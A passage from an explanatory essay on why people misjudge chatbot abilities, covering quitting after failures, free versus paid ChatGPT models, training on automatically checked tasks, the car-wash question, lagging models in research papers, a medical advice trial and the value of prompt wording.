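The experiment tested a model from 2023, and a current model may well solve the case. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong, so the 19-point drop doesn't show how often consultants would have met such a problem in ordinary work. The experiment is still useful as evidence that competent people can misjudge where a model's abilities end, even in their own profession.

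### Why people who quit stay wrong

A mistaken first impression would matter less if people later corrected it. Suppose a model succeeds 80% of the time if it suits a user's tasks and 20% of the time if it doesn't, and before trying it she thinks the two are equally likely. A failure is four times as likely if the model doesn't suit her tasks, so after one failure she should put the chance that it does at 20%. If she treats the failure as ten times as likely instead, she will put the chance at about 9%.

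Now suppose that people quit once they think the model is more likely to be unsuitable than suitable. Among those it would suit, 20% fail on the first try and quit. The rest continue, but some quit later after further failures. If q is the share who eventually quit, then q = 0.2 + 0.8q², because someone whose first try succeeds must fall back to even odds and then below them before quitting. The solution is q = 0.25, so a quarter of the people the model suits eventually abandon it.

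| Out of 100 people | Quit after one try | Quit eventually |
|---|---|---|
| Model suits them, failures weighed correctly | 20 | 25 |
| Model suits them, failures treated as 10-to-1 evidence | 20 | about 46 |
| Model doesn't suit them, failures weighed correctly | 80 | 100 |

Overreacting to failure makes no difference on the first try, when one failure is enough to make anyone quit, but it can matter later. After a success followed by a failure, a user who weighs the evidence correctly is back at even odds and still willing to continue, while one who treats the failure as 10-to-1 evidence drops to 29% and quits.

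People who overestimate the model discover their mistake by using it more. Of the 100 people it doesn't suit, 20 are lucky on the first try and come away impressed, but they keep using it and find out it doesn't suit them when it keeps failing. On average, the 100 quit after fewer than two tries. The 25 who wrongly gave up never discover their mistake, because they have stopped using the model. Every lasting mistake in the example is therefore an underestimate, even when nobody reasons badly.

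Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid won't sit on a cold one again. They argued that behaviour that looks like a cautious temperament can come from learning by repeating what worked and dropping what didn't. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell later extended the theory to people who choose a disappointing option less often without giving it up entirely. Someone who goes back to a chatbot twice a year would fit that description.

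Dreyfuss and Raux reach a similar result for AI. In their mathematical model, a firm decides which tasks to give to AI and learns only from those tasks. A firm that is pessimistic about AI can avoid it indefinitely, however good the AI is, because it never sees evidence against its pessimism. A firm that fully projects human difficulty onto AI also never settles on using it for only some tasks. If the AI beats people at one of the two kinds of task, the firm infers that the AI is more able in general and expects it to beat people at the other kind too.

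They tested this all-or-nothing tendency by having 117 people make 60 decisions about whether to give a mathematics problem to a person or an AI, and showing them the result each time. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems. When the researchers presented the AI as a humanlike assistant called Morgan, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for everything and 55% chose the best policy. When they presented it as a black box, those shares were 15% and 73%.

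An earlier and larger group of 309 people showed the same fall in overuse but did not make the best choice more often. Dreyfuss and Raux think many in that group had misjudged which problems people find hard, and so labelled the problems more clearly for the second group. The improvement from 55% to 73% is therefore less certain than the fall in overuse.

This experiment suggests that overestimates don't always correct themselves. A third of the participants who worked with Morgan still overused it after dozens of results. The bad model in the quitting example fails most of the time, so its users are bound to notice. But Morgan solved two-thirds of the easy problems, which may have looked good enough to anyone who didn't track how often people solved them.

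### Do people judge machines more harshly?

The 10-to-1 figure in the example is invented, but there is evidence that people overreact to machines' mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people lose confidence in a forecasting algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Seeing the algorithm perform made people less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it beat the human. But these were statistical forecasts, and a chatbot gives its user more chance to intervene. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. Being able to rephrase a question or correct an answer might have a similar effect, at least on people who use the chatbot long enough to try it.

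High expectations may be part of the reason, because someone who expects a machine to be perfect has a lot to revise after one mistake. In Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematics experiment, participants put ChatGPT's chance of success at exactly 100% in 43% of their predictions, compared with 14% of their predictions about people. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues found a similar pattern with trivia questions in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023). Participants who had no feedback expected an AI to beat their own score by 3 points out of 12, and another person to beat it by only 0.8.

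Kelly and colleagues also gave some participants the true scores after each set of 12 questions. These participants' ratings improved quickly over the first four to six sets, or roughly 50 to 70 questions, and slowly after that. After 16 sets, they still rated the better AI systems about 0.6 points above equally accurate people. Unlike the bookkeeper, they kept receiving evidence whatever they thought of the AI.

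Ordinary experience may teach less, because users don't see the true scores. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked people to predict what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf in decisions involving, for example, risk and the timing of rewards. The average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose, and individuals' predictions leaned towards their own preferences. People with more experience of generative AI were no more accurate. The study asked about preferences rather than abilities, so the result may not apply to judging whether a model can do a task, but it is a reason to doubt that regular users automatically learn what to expect.

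### When giving up is sensible

Quitting after one failure is often the right decision. In the example, 100 of every 200 people quit after the first try, and the model is unsuitable for 80 of them. Trying again also takes time, since someone has to write the prompt and check the answer. *Cautious Exploitation*, a paper on how organisations search for better options, separates what an organisation believes about its options from its strategy for exploring them. Similarly, a person with an accurate belief about a chatbot still has to decide whether another try is worth it.

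Whether the bookkeeper should try again depends largely on how many similar tasks she has left. Suppose each try takes her 10 minutes and each success saves her 20. After one failure, she correctly estimates a 20% chance that the model suits her, which gives her next try a 32% chance of success. She would spend 10 minutes to save an average of 6.4, so if she has only one task left, she should do it herself.

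With more tasks ahead, she might try the model once more, try again if that works, and use it for everything else only if both tries succeed. There is a 16% chance that they will. Her belief would then be 80%, and each remaining task would save her 3.6 minutes on average. The plan saves time on average if she has at least nine tasks left. With 100 tasks, it saves her about 53 minutes on average, and far more if the model turns out to suit her.

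If she treats the first failure as 10-to-1 evidence, the same plan will seem worthwhile only if she has at least 45 tasks left. A person who needs a chatbot a few times a year loses little by giving up in either case. People with a few dozen suitable tasks lose more when they conclude from one bad answer that another try would waste their time.

The jagged frontier is also a reason to doubt the example's assumption that all her tasks are alike. If the model's skill at tax rules has little to do with its skill at drafting letters, her wrong answer is decent evidence of how well it handles tax rules but poor evidence of how well it drafts letters. Another tax question might only confirm what she already knows, so she would learn more from trying a few different jobs whose results she can check, including some she would find hard herself. She might also get better results from a newer model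 or a paid product than from the free version she tried.

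## Are casual and expert users using the same system?

The bookkeeper and the programmer both use ChatGPT, but the name covers several models of different ages and strengths. In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, argued that this explains much of the disagreement about what AI can do. He thought many people had tried the free version of ChatGPT sometime in 2025 and let the experience shape their views too much, and that they were laughing at the mistakes of models that no longer reflected the best products.

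Karpathy didn't think a better subscription would end the disagreement, because even the best models had improved most in programming, mathematics and research, and less noticeably in the searching, writing and advice that most people want from a chatbot. The people most impressed by AI were therefore those who paid for the strongest agents and also used them for technical work. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy contrasted OpenAI's voice mode, which was getting very simple questions wrong in Instagram videos, with Codex, which could spend an hour restructuring a whole code base.

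If the bookkeeper got a bad answer because the free model was old or weak, a better model should help. But if even the best models have improved little at her kind of work, she could pay $200 a month for ChatGPT Pro and still be disappointed.

### What free and paying users get

Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, made a similar complaint in December 2023 (quoted in Willison, 2023). When he asked audiences what they had used, almost everyone raised a hand for the free version of ChatGPT, but almost no one did for GPT-4, which OpenAI then kept for paying users. He suggested that giving away the "bad" AI was causing people to miss why a minority found the technology so important. This is plausible, but a show of hands can't separate cause from effect. People who already think highly of AI are more likely to pay for it, so some of that minority's enthusiasm probably came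 before the subscription.

Many people who did pay weren't using the strongest models either. Until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT users who wanted a reasoning model had to choose one from a menu. On 10 August Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the share of people using reasoning models each day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Willison (2025) took this as a sign of how few people had used the menu to switch from GPT-4o, the older standard model.

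Fast Company's *You're using ChatGPT all wrong* (2025) reported that only 1% of non-paying users had queried a reasoning model before GPT-5, but Altman's figures measure daily use. The share who had ever tried one could have been much higher. For example, if every free user had tried one on a single day in a 100-day period, the average daily share would still have been 1%.

The rise in the use of reasoning is more informative than the starting point, because people's work can't have changed much within a few days of GPT-5's release. The way the product offered reasoning had probably held its use down. Curiosity about a new model may account for some of the increase. Usage limits also mattered, since OpenAI first lowered them for Plus subscribers and then raised them. Dataconomy's *OpenAI now gives all GPT-5 users more reasoning power* (2025) reports that Altman expected the use of reasoning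 to grow greatly. In January 2026, OpenAI reported that 14% of active Enterprise users had never used reasoning, but that figure covers lifetime use in workplaces, so it doesn't show how far the daily share has risen since.

The voice mode in Karpathy's example was an extreme case of an old model inside a current product. When Willison asked ChatGPT's voice mode for its knowledge cutoff in April 2026, it gave April 2024, which suggested a model from the GPT-4o era. Models can be wrong about their own training, but the date fits with OpenAI's launch of that voice mode in the summer of 2024, as reported in Engadget's *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to*. Willison thought many people wouldn't realise how weak it was, because an AI that people can talk to seems as if it should be the smartest.

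Developers can have access to a better model than ChatGPT users do. *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026), published on 7 May, offered developers a voice model that OpenAI said could reason at the level of GPT-5. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new voice model brings GPT-5-level reasoning to real-time conversations* reported that similar features would come to ChatGPT soon, but ChatGPT users had to wait until 8 July. For those two months, a developer could build a product on the new model, while a person talking to ChatGPT still got the old one, however skilled she was.

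GPT-Live, the July update to ChatGPT's voice mode, gives free users a smaller model, GPT-Live-1 mini, by default, while Go, Plus and Pro subscribers get GPT-Live-1 (MacRumors, *OpenAI Introduces GPT-Live to Make ChatGPT Voice Feel Like a Real Conversation*, 2026). Both can pass harder requests to a stronger text model, GPT-5.5 at launch, and keep talking while it searches or reasons. This should narrow the difference between speaking and typing, provided that the voice model correctly identifies hard questions. A question that only looks easy might never reach the stronger model. *OpenAI just upgraded ChatGPT Voice in three ways* (Hall, 2026) reports further improvements on 23 September, so a judgment of ChatGPT's voice mode from the spring was out of date by the autumn.

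Voice can account for only some people's impressions. More than 150 million people use ChatGPT's voice and dictation features, according to Libertatea's *Ce sunt GPT-Live-1 și GPT-Live-1 mini din ChatGPT*, and OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* puts the total number of users at more than 1 billion, so very roughly one user in seven uses these features. The share who hold spoken conversations must be smaller, because some of those people only use dictation, which turns speech into a text prompt.

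### Why programming improved fastest

Karpathy's explanation for the uneven progress starts with how developers train models. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the results. In a November 2025 post that Willison quotes, Karpathy wrote that such training requires a task the model can restart and attempt a great many times, and an automatic process that can reward each attempt.

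Repairing a faulty program meets all three conditions. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a repair and 10 of them pass a set of tests. Training then makes the model slightly more likely to produce work like those 10 and less likely to produce work like the other 90. The developer can restore the original fault and repeat the process, then do the same with thousands of other faults. If testing each attempt takes a second, checking 1,000 attempts takes about 17 minutes, while a person marking 1,000 essays at 10 minutes each would need about 167 hours.

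Essays are also harder to mark correctly. Suppose 10 out of 100 essays are good, and a marker misjudges 30% of each kind, good and bad. She passes 7 good essays and 27 bad ones, so only about a fifth of the rewarded essays deserve it. Training can still help, since a good essay is more likely to pass than a bad one, but it will be slower. It can also go wrong if the marker's mistakes follow a pattern. For example, if she tends to pass essays that sound confident, the model will learn to sound confident.

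In December 2025, Karpathy called training on automatically checked rewards the year's major addition to how developers make language models. He said that models trained this way on mathematics and code learn to break problems into intermediate steps and to go back and forth until they find a solution. Much of what people now call reasoning came from this training, so it isn't surprising that reasoning helps most with problems like those used in training.

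Commercial incentives also favor technical work such as programming. Karpathy argued that businesses get more value from it than from ordinary chatbot requests, so AI companies assign the largest share of their staff to improving it. He gave no figures, and he no longer worked at OpenAI. But companies have good reason to invest in a domain where training works unusually well and customers will pay for the results.

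Computers can check some tasks that aren't technical, such as the bookkeeper's tax question, which had a right answer. A developer could train a model on thousands of such questions, though someone would have to write them and revise them whenever the law changed. Advice on how to tell a client that his records are a mess is much harder to score. The theory therefore predicts that models' performance will vary within her job as well as between her job and the programmer's.

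Karpathy's opinion of coding agents changed sharply within a few months. In October 2025 he said they had been unhelpful overall on nanochat, his project to build a small ChatGPT-like system. They handled routine code well but kept misunderstanding his, because it was unlike most code on the internet. In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". If he had stopped trying them in October, he would have remained a sceptic with good evidence. The new models probably explain most of the change, but some of it may be because he was judging the agents on one unusual project in October and on programming in general in February.

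### The car-wash question

One of the simple questions in those videos was about a car wash. It began with a Mastodon user called Kévin, who asked four chatbots whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash his car. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), the chatbots were Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four told him to walk, although the car has to be there to be washed. The question spread across social media in February 2026. *The Car Wash Test*, a blog post, reports that its writer first saw the question in a YouTube video that used the voice mode of a mobile app.

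Karpathy's explanation fits such videos well. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the question ten times, and GPT-4o was wrong every time. But age and price alone don't explain the results for newer models.

| Model | Correct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 10 |
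| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 |

GPT-5.2 did much worse than the older GPT-5. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, an older and cheaper model than Gemini 2.5 Pro, never made a mistake. Only 5 of the 53 models were right every time, and 33 were never right. Three in ten people who asked GPT-5 once could expect to see it fail, so people could disagree about it even if they used the same model and the same words.

Wunderlich wrote the article for Opper, a company that sells access to models, and used each provider's default settings. Some models may therefore have done little or no reasoning before answering. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes Chris Hay, an IBM scientist, who said the models that failed were usually small or had reasoning switched off. That may explain GPT-5.2's score, but it doesn't explain why Flash Lite did so well. When 10,000 people answered the same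 question online, 71.5% correctly chose to drive.

Instructions that the user never sees can matter as much as the model. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports tests of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model recommended driving in all 100 trials when a short prompt asked it to work through the situation, task, action and result. When the researchers put the same instructions inside two longer prompts of the kind a commercial product uses, the model recommended driving in 0 of 20 trials with one and 6 of 20 with the other. Two products built on the same model could therefore give opposite answers.

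Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist, said models no longer get the original question wrong because they have learned it from Reddit. In later tests, models still got similar questions wrong. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, wrote 142 everyday questions in which an unstated requirement rules out the tempting answer. When something had to be present at the destination, as with the car, 14 models averaged 61.5%, compared with 82–93% for other kinds of requirement. GPT-5.4, a much more recent model than the one behind the old voice mode, scored 60.6%.

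The researchers also varied the distance for seven models whose internal probabilities they could read. Six favoured walking when the car wash was 100 metres away and switched to driving only at some distance between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The need for the car should have settled the question, but it made the models only slightly more likely to choose driving.

A right answer can also mislead, because a model that recommends driving whenever a car comes up will pass the car-wash test but also recommend driving 50 metres just to buy a gift card there. Li and colleagues tested for this with 100 pairs of questions in which a small change removes the hidden requirement, such as changing the item to be moved from a couch to a lamp. They measured how often a model chose the option that meets the requirement when the requirement applied, and subtracted how often it chose that option when the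 requirement was removed. A perfect score is 1, and a model that always gives the same answer scores 0.

| | Requirement applies | Requirement removed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| People | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as people, although the people's score is somewhat inflated because the researchers used their answers to choose the questions. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but it scored lower because it also found requirements that weren't there.

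But DeepSeek V4 Pro came near the bottom in a harder test. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests for something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, surrounded by numbers that could prompt a model to start calculating. DeepSeek V4 Pro noticed the problem and refused to go along with it only 14.4% of the time. GPT-5.5, which GPT-Live consulted on harder requests at launch, did so 45.5% of the time, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, did so 54.8% of the time. The researchers deliberately kept requests that had made a model fail, so these figures don't show how often models make such mistakes in everyday use.

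Wu and colleagues also found that the models often knew the relevant fact when asked about it without the surrounding task. They conclude that the models have the knowledge but the task fails to elicit it. Their evidence comes largely from cases where a model had noticed the problem and complied anyway, so it isn't surprising that the knowledge was there. Their finding that changing the prompt alone avoided many of the failures is more useful to an ordinary user.

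The car-wash question therefore supports only part of Karpathy's argument. An old voice model was a poor guide to what the best systems of early 2026 could do, but recent paid models still made similar mistakes on questions they hadn't seen. People who laughed at the video were right to suspect that AI could still miss something obvious, even if they wrongly concluded that it couldn't restructure a code base.

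### Researchers test older models too

Researchers can choose which model to test and are supposed to record what they did, which should help them avoid the bookkeeper's problem. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that tested language models on applied work, including medicine, law, programming and education. They used a language model to screen 112,303 candidates and kept 18,574. Where they could, they compared the ECI score of each paper's strongest model with that of the best model publicly available on the day of the test.

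Across 12,668 papers, the tested model was a median of 10.45 points behind. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 7.9 points behind Claude Opus 4.5, a later and higher-tier model from the same company. The gap in the papers grew by about 4 points a year. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was still the most common main model in papers from the first quarter of 2026.

However, the size of the gap depends heavily on a guess about when the tests took place. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could analyse included a test date. For the rest, they assumed the test happened 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. If the tests took place earlier, when the best models were weaker, this assumption would make the gap look too large. The median changed a great deal when Gringras and Salahshoor assumed other dates.

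| Date of the test | Papers | Median gap (ECI points) |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed: day of publication | 12,671 | 14.84 |
| Assumed: 180 days before | 12,668 | 10.45 |
| Assumed: 365 days before | 12,649 | 3.83 |
| Stated in the paper | 746 | 3.52 |

The last two figures are very close, so researchers may typically run their tests about a year before publication. But papers that state a date may differ from the rest in other ways. For example, 28% of the medical papers gave a date, compared with 5% of the programming papers.

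The 3.52 figure is probably the better guide to whether researchers choose weak models, and it suggests they do so less than the headline figure implies. At least a quarter of the papers with stated dates tested the best model available at the time. The 14.84 figure is more relevant to someone reading a new paper to find out what AI can do now, because it compares the tested model with the best one available when the paper came out.

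Some of the gap also depends on which model "ChatGPT" refers to. Many papers identify the model they tested only as "ChatGPT", which the main analysis counted as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023. When Gringras and Salahshoor instead interpreted the name based on each paper's date, the median gap fell to 9.01.

They also found differences between tiers. In 4,014 papers, researchers tested a model when a stronger one from the same family, released within 90 days of it, was already available. The stronger model was ahead by a median of 12.63 points. But 2,588 of these papers involve the same pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose listed release dates are exactly 90 days apart. Moving GPT-4's date by one day lowers the median to 8.54, though the comparison still covers 3,965 papers. The comparison also doesn't show how often researchers use a weaker tier, since it includes only papers where a stronger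 model was available.

Readers often can't tell how the researchers ran the model either. Among papers on models that can reason, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts said whether reasoning was on. Even so, an estimated 52.5% of all abstracts, give or take about 5 points, drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general. The language model that classified the abstracts had put the figure at a little over 40%, but Gringras and Salahshoor raised it after comparing the model's classifications with their own for 231 abstracts.

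They give an invented example of how this could mislead people. A study tests GPT-4o mini, a small model, without reasoning, tools or web search. Its abstract says that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper then reports that AI fails at it. A doctor who reads the article is in effect learning about AI from a secondhand account of one test of a weak version.

The negative findings may still be right. If old models were the main reason for disappointing results, we would expect papers with negative conclusions to have tested models further behind the frontier than papers with positive conclusions did. Instead, their models were about 0.3 points closer to it, a difference well within the margin of error. The papers cover different tasks, so this comparison can't show what a newer model would have done on any one task. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat the studies, and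 they warn that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth".

Sometimes a weaker model is the right one to test. A researcher who wants to know what patients learn from a free chatbot should test the free chatbot, even if it scores 10 points below the best model. But reporting the result as a finding about AI in general would be a mistake. A positive result can mislead in the same way if a school reads that AI shows promise in tutoring and buys a product that uses a weaker model than the one in the study.

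## How much depends on the user's skill?

Two people using the same model can get very different results because one describes the problem better or is better at spotting a wrong answer. A medical trial published in February 2026 suggests how much this can matter. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of a patient's symptoms, life and medical history, and asked them to act as that patient. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

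Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. The trial ran from August to October 2024, so the models are old, and none of them generated reasoning tokens.

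| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | 1.76 times the odds of participants using a model | no significant difference from participants using a model |

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If a third of the participants using a model named a relevant condition, their odds were 1 to 2, and odds 1.76 times as high would put the control group at about 47%. People using the models therefore did clearly worse than the control group at naming conditions. The trial's abstract says they did no better on either measure, which is true but less specific. On the choice of action, participants were right about 43% of the time overall, and having a model made no detectable difference.

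### Where the information went missing

The models mentioned at least one relevant condition in about 69% of conversations. That is 26 points below their score when the researchers gave them the full scenario, and participants' final answers scored at least 34 points lower still. Accuracy therefore seems to have fallen more after a model mentioned a relevant condition than before.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in just 7 of those 16. One person whose scenario described gallstones never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

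Two other participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, the symptoms of a bleed around the brain. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the person advised to seek emergency care had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a well-known warning sign of such a bleed. Bean and colleagues give this as an example of the models' inconsistency, but the missing detail may explain the difference.

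The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more details. In two others, the reply focused on a single term, such as "Saudi Arabia", that had little to do with the case. In one conversation, a model gave part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number, neither of which would help a patient in Britain.

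Participants had trouble recognising a right answer even when a model gave one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap between the models and their users. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, which favours longer answers, and a model asked for all the relevant conditions may well have listed more than the users' average of 1.33. When models and users each had to choose a single course of action, the models led by only about 13 points.

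Bean and colleagues also had GPT-4o play the patient and consult the same three models. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time. A more articulate person might have got similar results from the same models, although GPT-4o may have used medical knowledge that its instructions told it to ignore. The simulation was a poor substitute for testing people, because simulated patients and people named the right conditions in different scenarios.

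Blaming all this on the participants' lack of skill would be a bit unfair, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter. Doctors ask them questions for that reason. A chatbot that asked whether the headache came on suddenly would have depended less on the user's skill. Newer models may be better at this, but Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether higher scores on medical tests will lead to better results with real users.

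### How people adapt to a better model

Nobody in the medical trial found out during a conversation whether the model's advice was right. People can learn quickly when they see their results, as Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. In December 2023, they asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture by describing it to an image model. Participants had 25 minutes to make at least ten attempts, with the target picture beside their attempts on the screen, and the best fifth earned a bonus.

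The researchers wanted to know how much of the benefit of a better model comes from the model itself and how much from prompt adaptation, the changes users make to their prompts as they learn how the model responds. They randomly assigned each participant to DALL-E 2, the more capable DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting each prompt without telling the user.

They describe the quality of a result, Q, with the formula

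Q = 1 − exp(−θsx)

where θ is the model's capacity, s is the user's skill and x is the effort she puts into her prompts. Quality approaches 1, a perfect result, but each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. If each unit of effort also costs her k, she does best to maximise Q − kx. That gives an effort of x = ln(θs/k)/(θs) and a quality of 1 − k/(θs), which rises with both the model's capacity and her skill.

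Suppose k is 0.1 and an upgrade raises the model's capacity from 0.3 to 0.5. These invented numbers give the following results for two users.

| | Quality for a user with skill 0.5 | Quality for a user with skill 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| New model, same effort as before | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| New model, best effort for that model | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The less skilled user gains 0.27, with 0.16 from the model and 0.11 from the extra effort that the better model makes worthwhile. The more skilled user puts in less effort and accepts slightly lower quality to save time. Jahani and colleagues state generally that a more capable model encourages more effort, but under their own formula that holds only while θs is below about 2.72 times k. As they predict, the upgrade also narrows the gap in quality between the two users, from 0.33 to 0.20.

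To measure the two effects, the researchers ran prompts that people had written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3. Any improvement had to come from the model, since the words were the same. They then compared the results with those from prompts that other participants had written for DALL-E 3. They scored each picture with a program that measures how similar two images are, and averaged the scores of ten pictures per prompt because the same prompt can produce different images.

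DALL-E 3 users beat DALL-E 2 users by 0.0164 on this measure, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. In the replay, the model accounted for 51% of the gain and the changed prompts for 49%. But the reported p-value of 0.024 for the changed prompts implies that their share could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 90%.

DALL-E 3 users wrote prompts that were 24% longer on average than those of DALL-E 2 users. Nouns and adjectives made up about the same share of both groups' prompts, so the extra words were probably description rather than padding. DALL-E 3 users also reused and refined their earlier prompts more often. On DALL-E 2, their prompts produced pictures no better than those from prompts written for that model, so the extra detail helped only on the more capable model.

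Weaker performers gained more from the upgrade to DALL-E 3. The published estimates fit the average gain only if the researchers ranked performance on a scale up to 100, in which case the gain falls from about 0.022 for the weakest performers to 0.011 for the strongest. Automatically rewriting users' prompts with GPT-4 removed 58% of the benefit of DALL-E 3, often because GPT-4 added details the user hadn't asked for. It had no access to the target picture, so it couldn't check whether its additions would help.

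Adapting prompts is probably easier when copying a picture than in most uses of chat, because participants knew exactly what they wanted and could see at a glance how close they had come. A person who asks for medical advice doesn't know exactly what the answer should be and can't easily tell how close the reply is. The image models also had no memory of earlier attempts and couldn't ask questions, so users had to put everything into each prompt, whereas a chatbot can ask for missing details over several messages.

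The experiment shows that ordinary people can adapt to a new model within half an hour without training, and that testing a new model with old prompts can underestimate it. But its 49% figure shouldn't be applied to letters, tax questions or software. The closest parallel in chat is work whose results the user can judge immediately, such as the layout of a table.

### What skilled users do

The bookkeeper could approach her question about a tax rule more skillfully. She could begin by telling the model the country, the tax year, the type of business and the facts that make the case unusual. She could then ask it to find the rule, ask it separately to apply the rule, and do the arithmetic in a spreadsheet, so that she could see where an error entered. If the first answer looked wrong, she could say why and ask again, and she could check the result against the tax authority's guidance before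 using it. She could also use web search for a rule that changed recently, or a reasoning model for a complicated case.

She already has one advantage over the participants in the medical trial, since she could tell that the answer was wrong. Her professional knowledge let her do this. It has little to do with AI, but it may matter more than anything she could learn about writing prompts.

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) measures how often people do some of these things. Claude checked 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026 for 11 behaviours that Anthropic regards as signs of skilled use. In 85.7% of the conversations, the user built on earlier replies instead of accepting the first one. According to Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index*, users clarified their goal in about half the conversations and gave examples of a good result in around 41%. They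 said how they wanted Claude to work with them in only 30%, for instance by asking it to point out mistaken assumptions.

These percentages probably overstate ordinary users' skill. Anthropic included only conversations with several exchanges, so someone like the bookkeeper, who asked one question and left, wouldn't appear in them.

Users who refined their requests were also 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning and 4 times as likely to notice that it lacked context. But longer conversations give people more chances to do everything on the list, so this doesn't mean that one habit leads to another. The index also doesn't measure whether the work turned out well. The tenure comparison described earlier does measure success, but experienced users had an advantage of only about 4 points.

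In about 12% of the conversations, Claude produced something like a document, an app or a piece of code. Users gave more direction in these conversations, and were 14.7 points more likely to clarify their goal and 13.4 points more likely to provide examples. But they were 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to notice missing context. Anthropic suggests that polished work may look finished to users, but also that they may check it outside the conversation, by running the code or showing the document to a colleague.

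### Do prompt tricks still help?

Much advice on using chatbots recommends fixed phrases that are supposed to improve any request, such as "please" or "think step by step". *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), a Wharton School study, tested several wordings on GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. The researchers asked each model 198 graduate-level science questions, repeating each question 100 times with each wording.

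Replacing "please" with "I order you" raised GPT-4o's success rate by more than 60 percentage points on some questions and lowered it by more than 60 on others. Over all 198 questions, the differences nearly cancelled out. The largest changes were picked from many comparisons, so chance probably inflated them a little. Even so, a user who tries a phrase on one hard question can easily become convinced that it helps or hurts, when it makes no difference on average.

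Telling the model how to format its answer had a more consistent effect. The share of questions that GPT-4o answered correctly all 100 times rose by 8.6 percentage points. But the share it answered correctly most of the time barely changed, so the instruction seems to have made GPT-4o more reliable on questions it could already answer, without enabling it to answer more. Meincke and colleagues caution that formatting instructions may help or hurt depending on the model and the setting.

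Newer models may also need less help with reasoning. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on a set of school mathematics problems. The models received each problem in three ways: alone, with the phrase "Let's think step by step", and with worked examples from the same collection.

| Model | Problem alone | With "Let's think step by step" | Best result with worked examples |
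|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B, specialised in mathematics | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, general but improved at reasoning | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |

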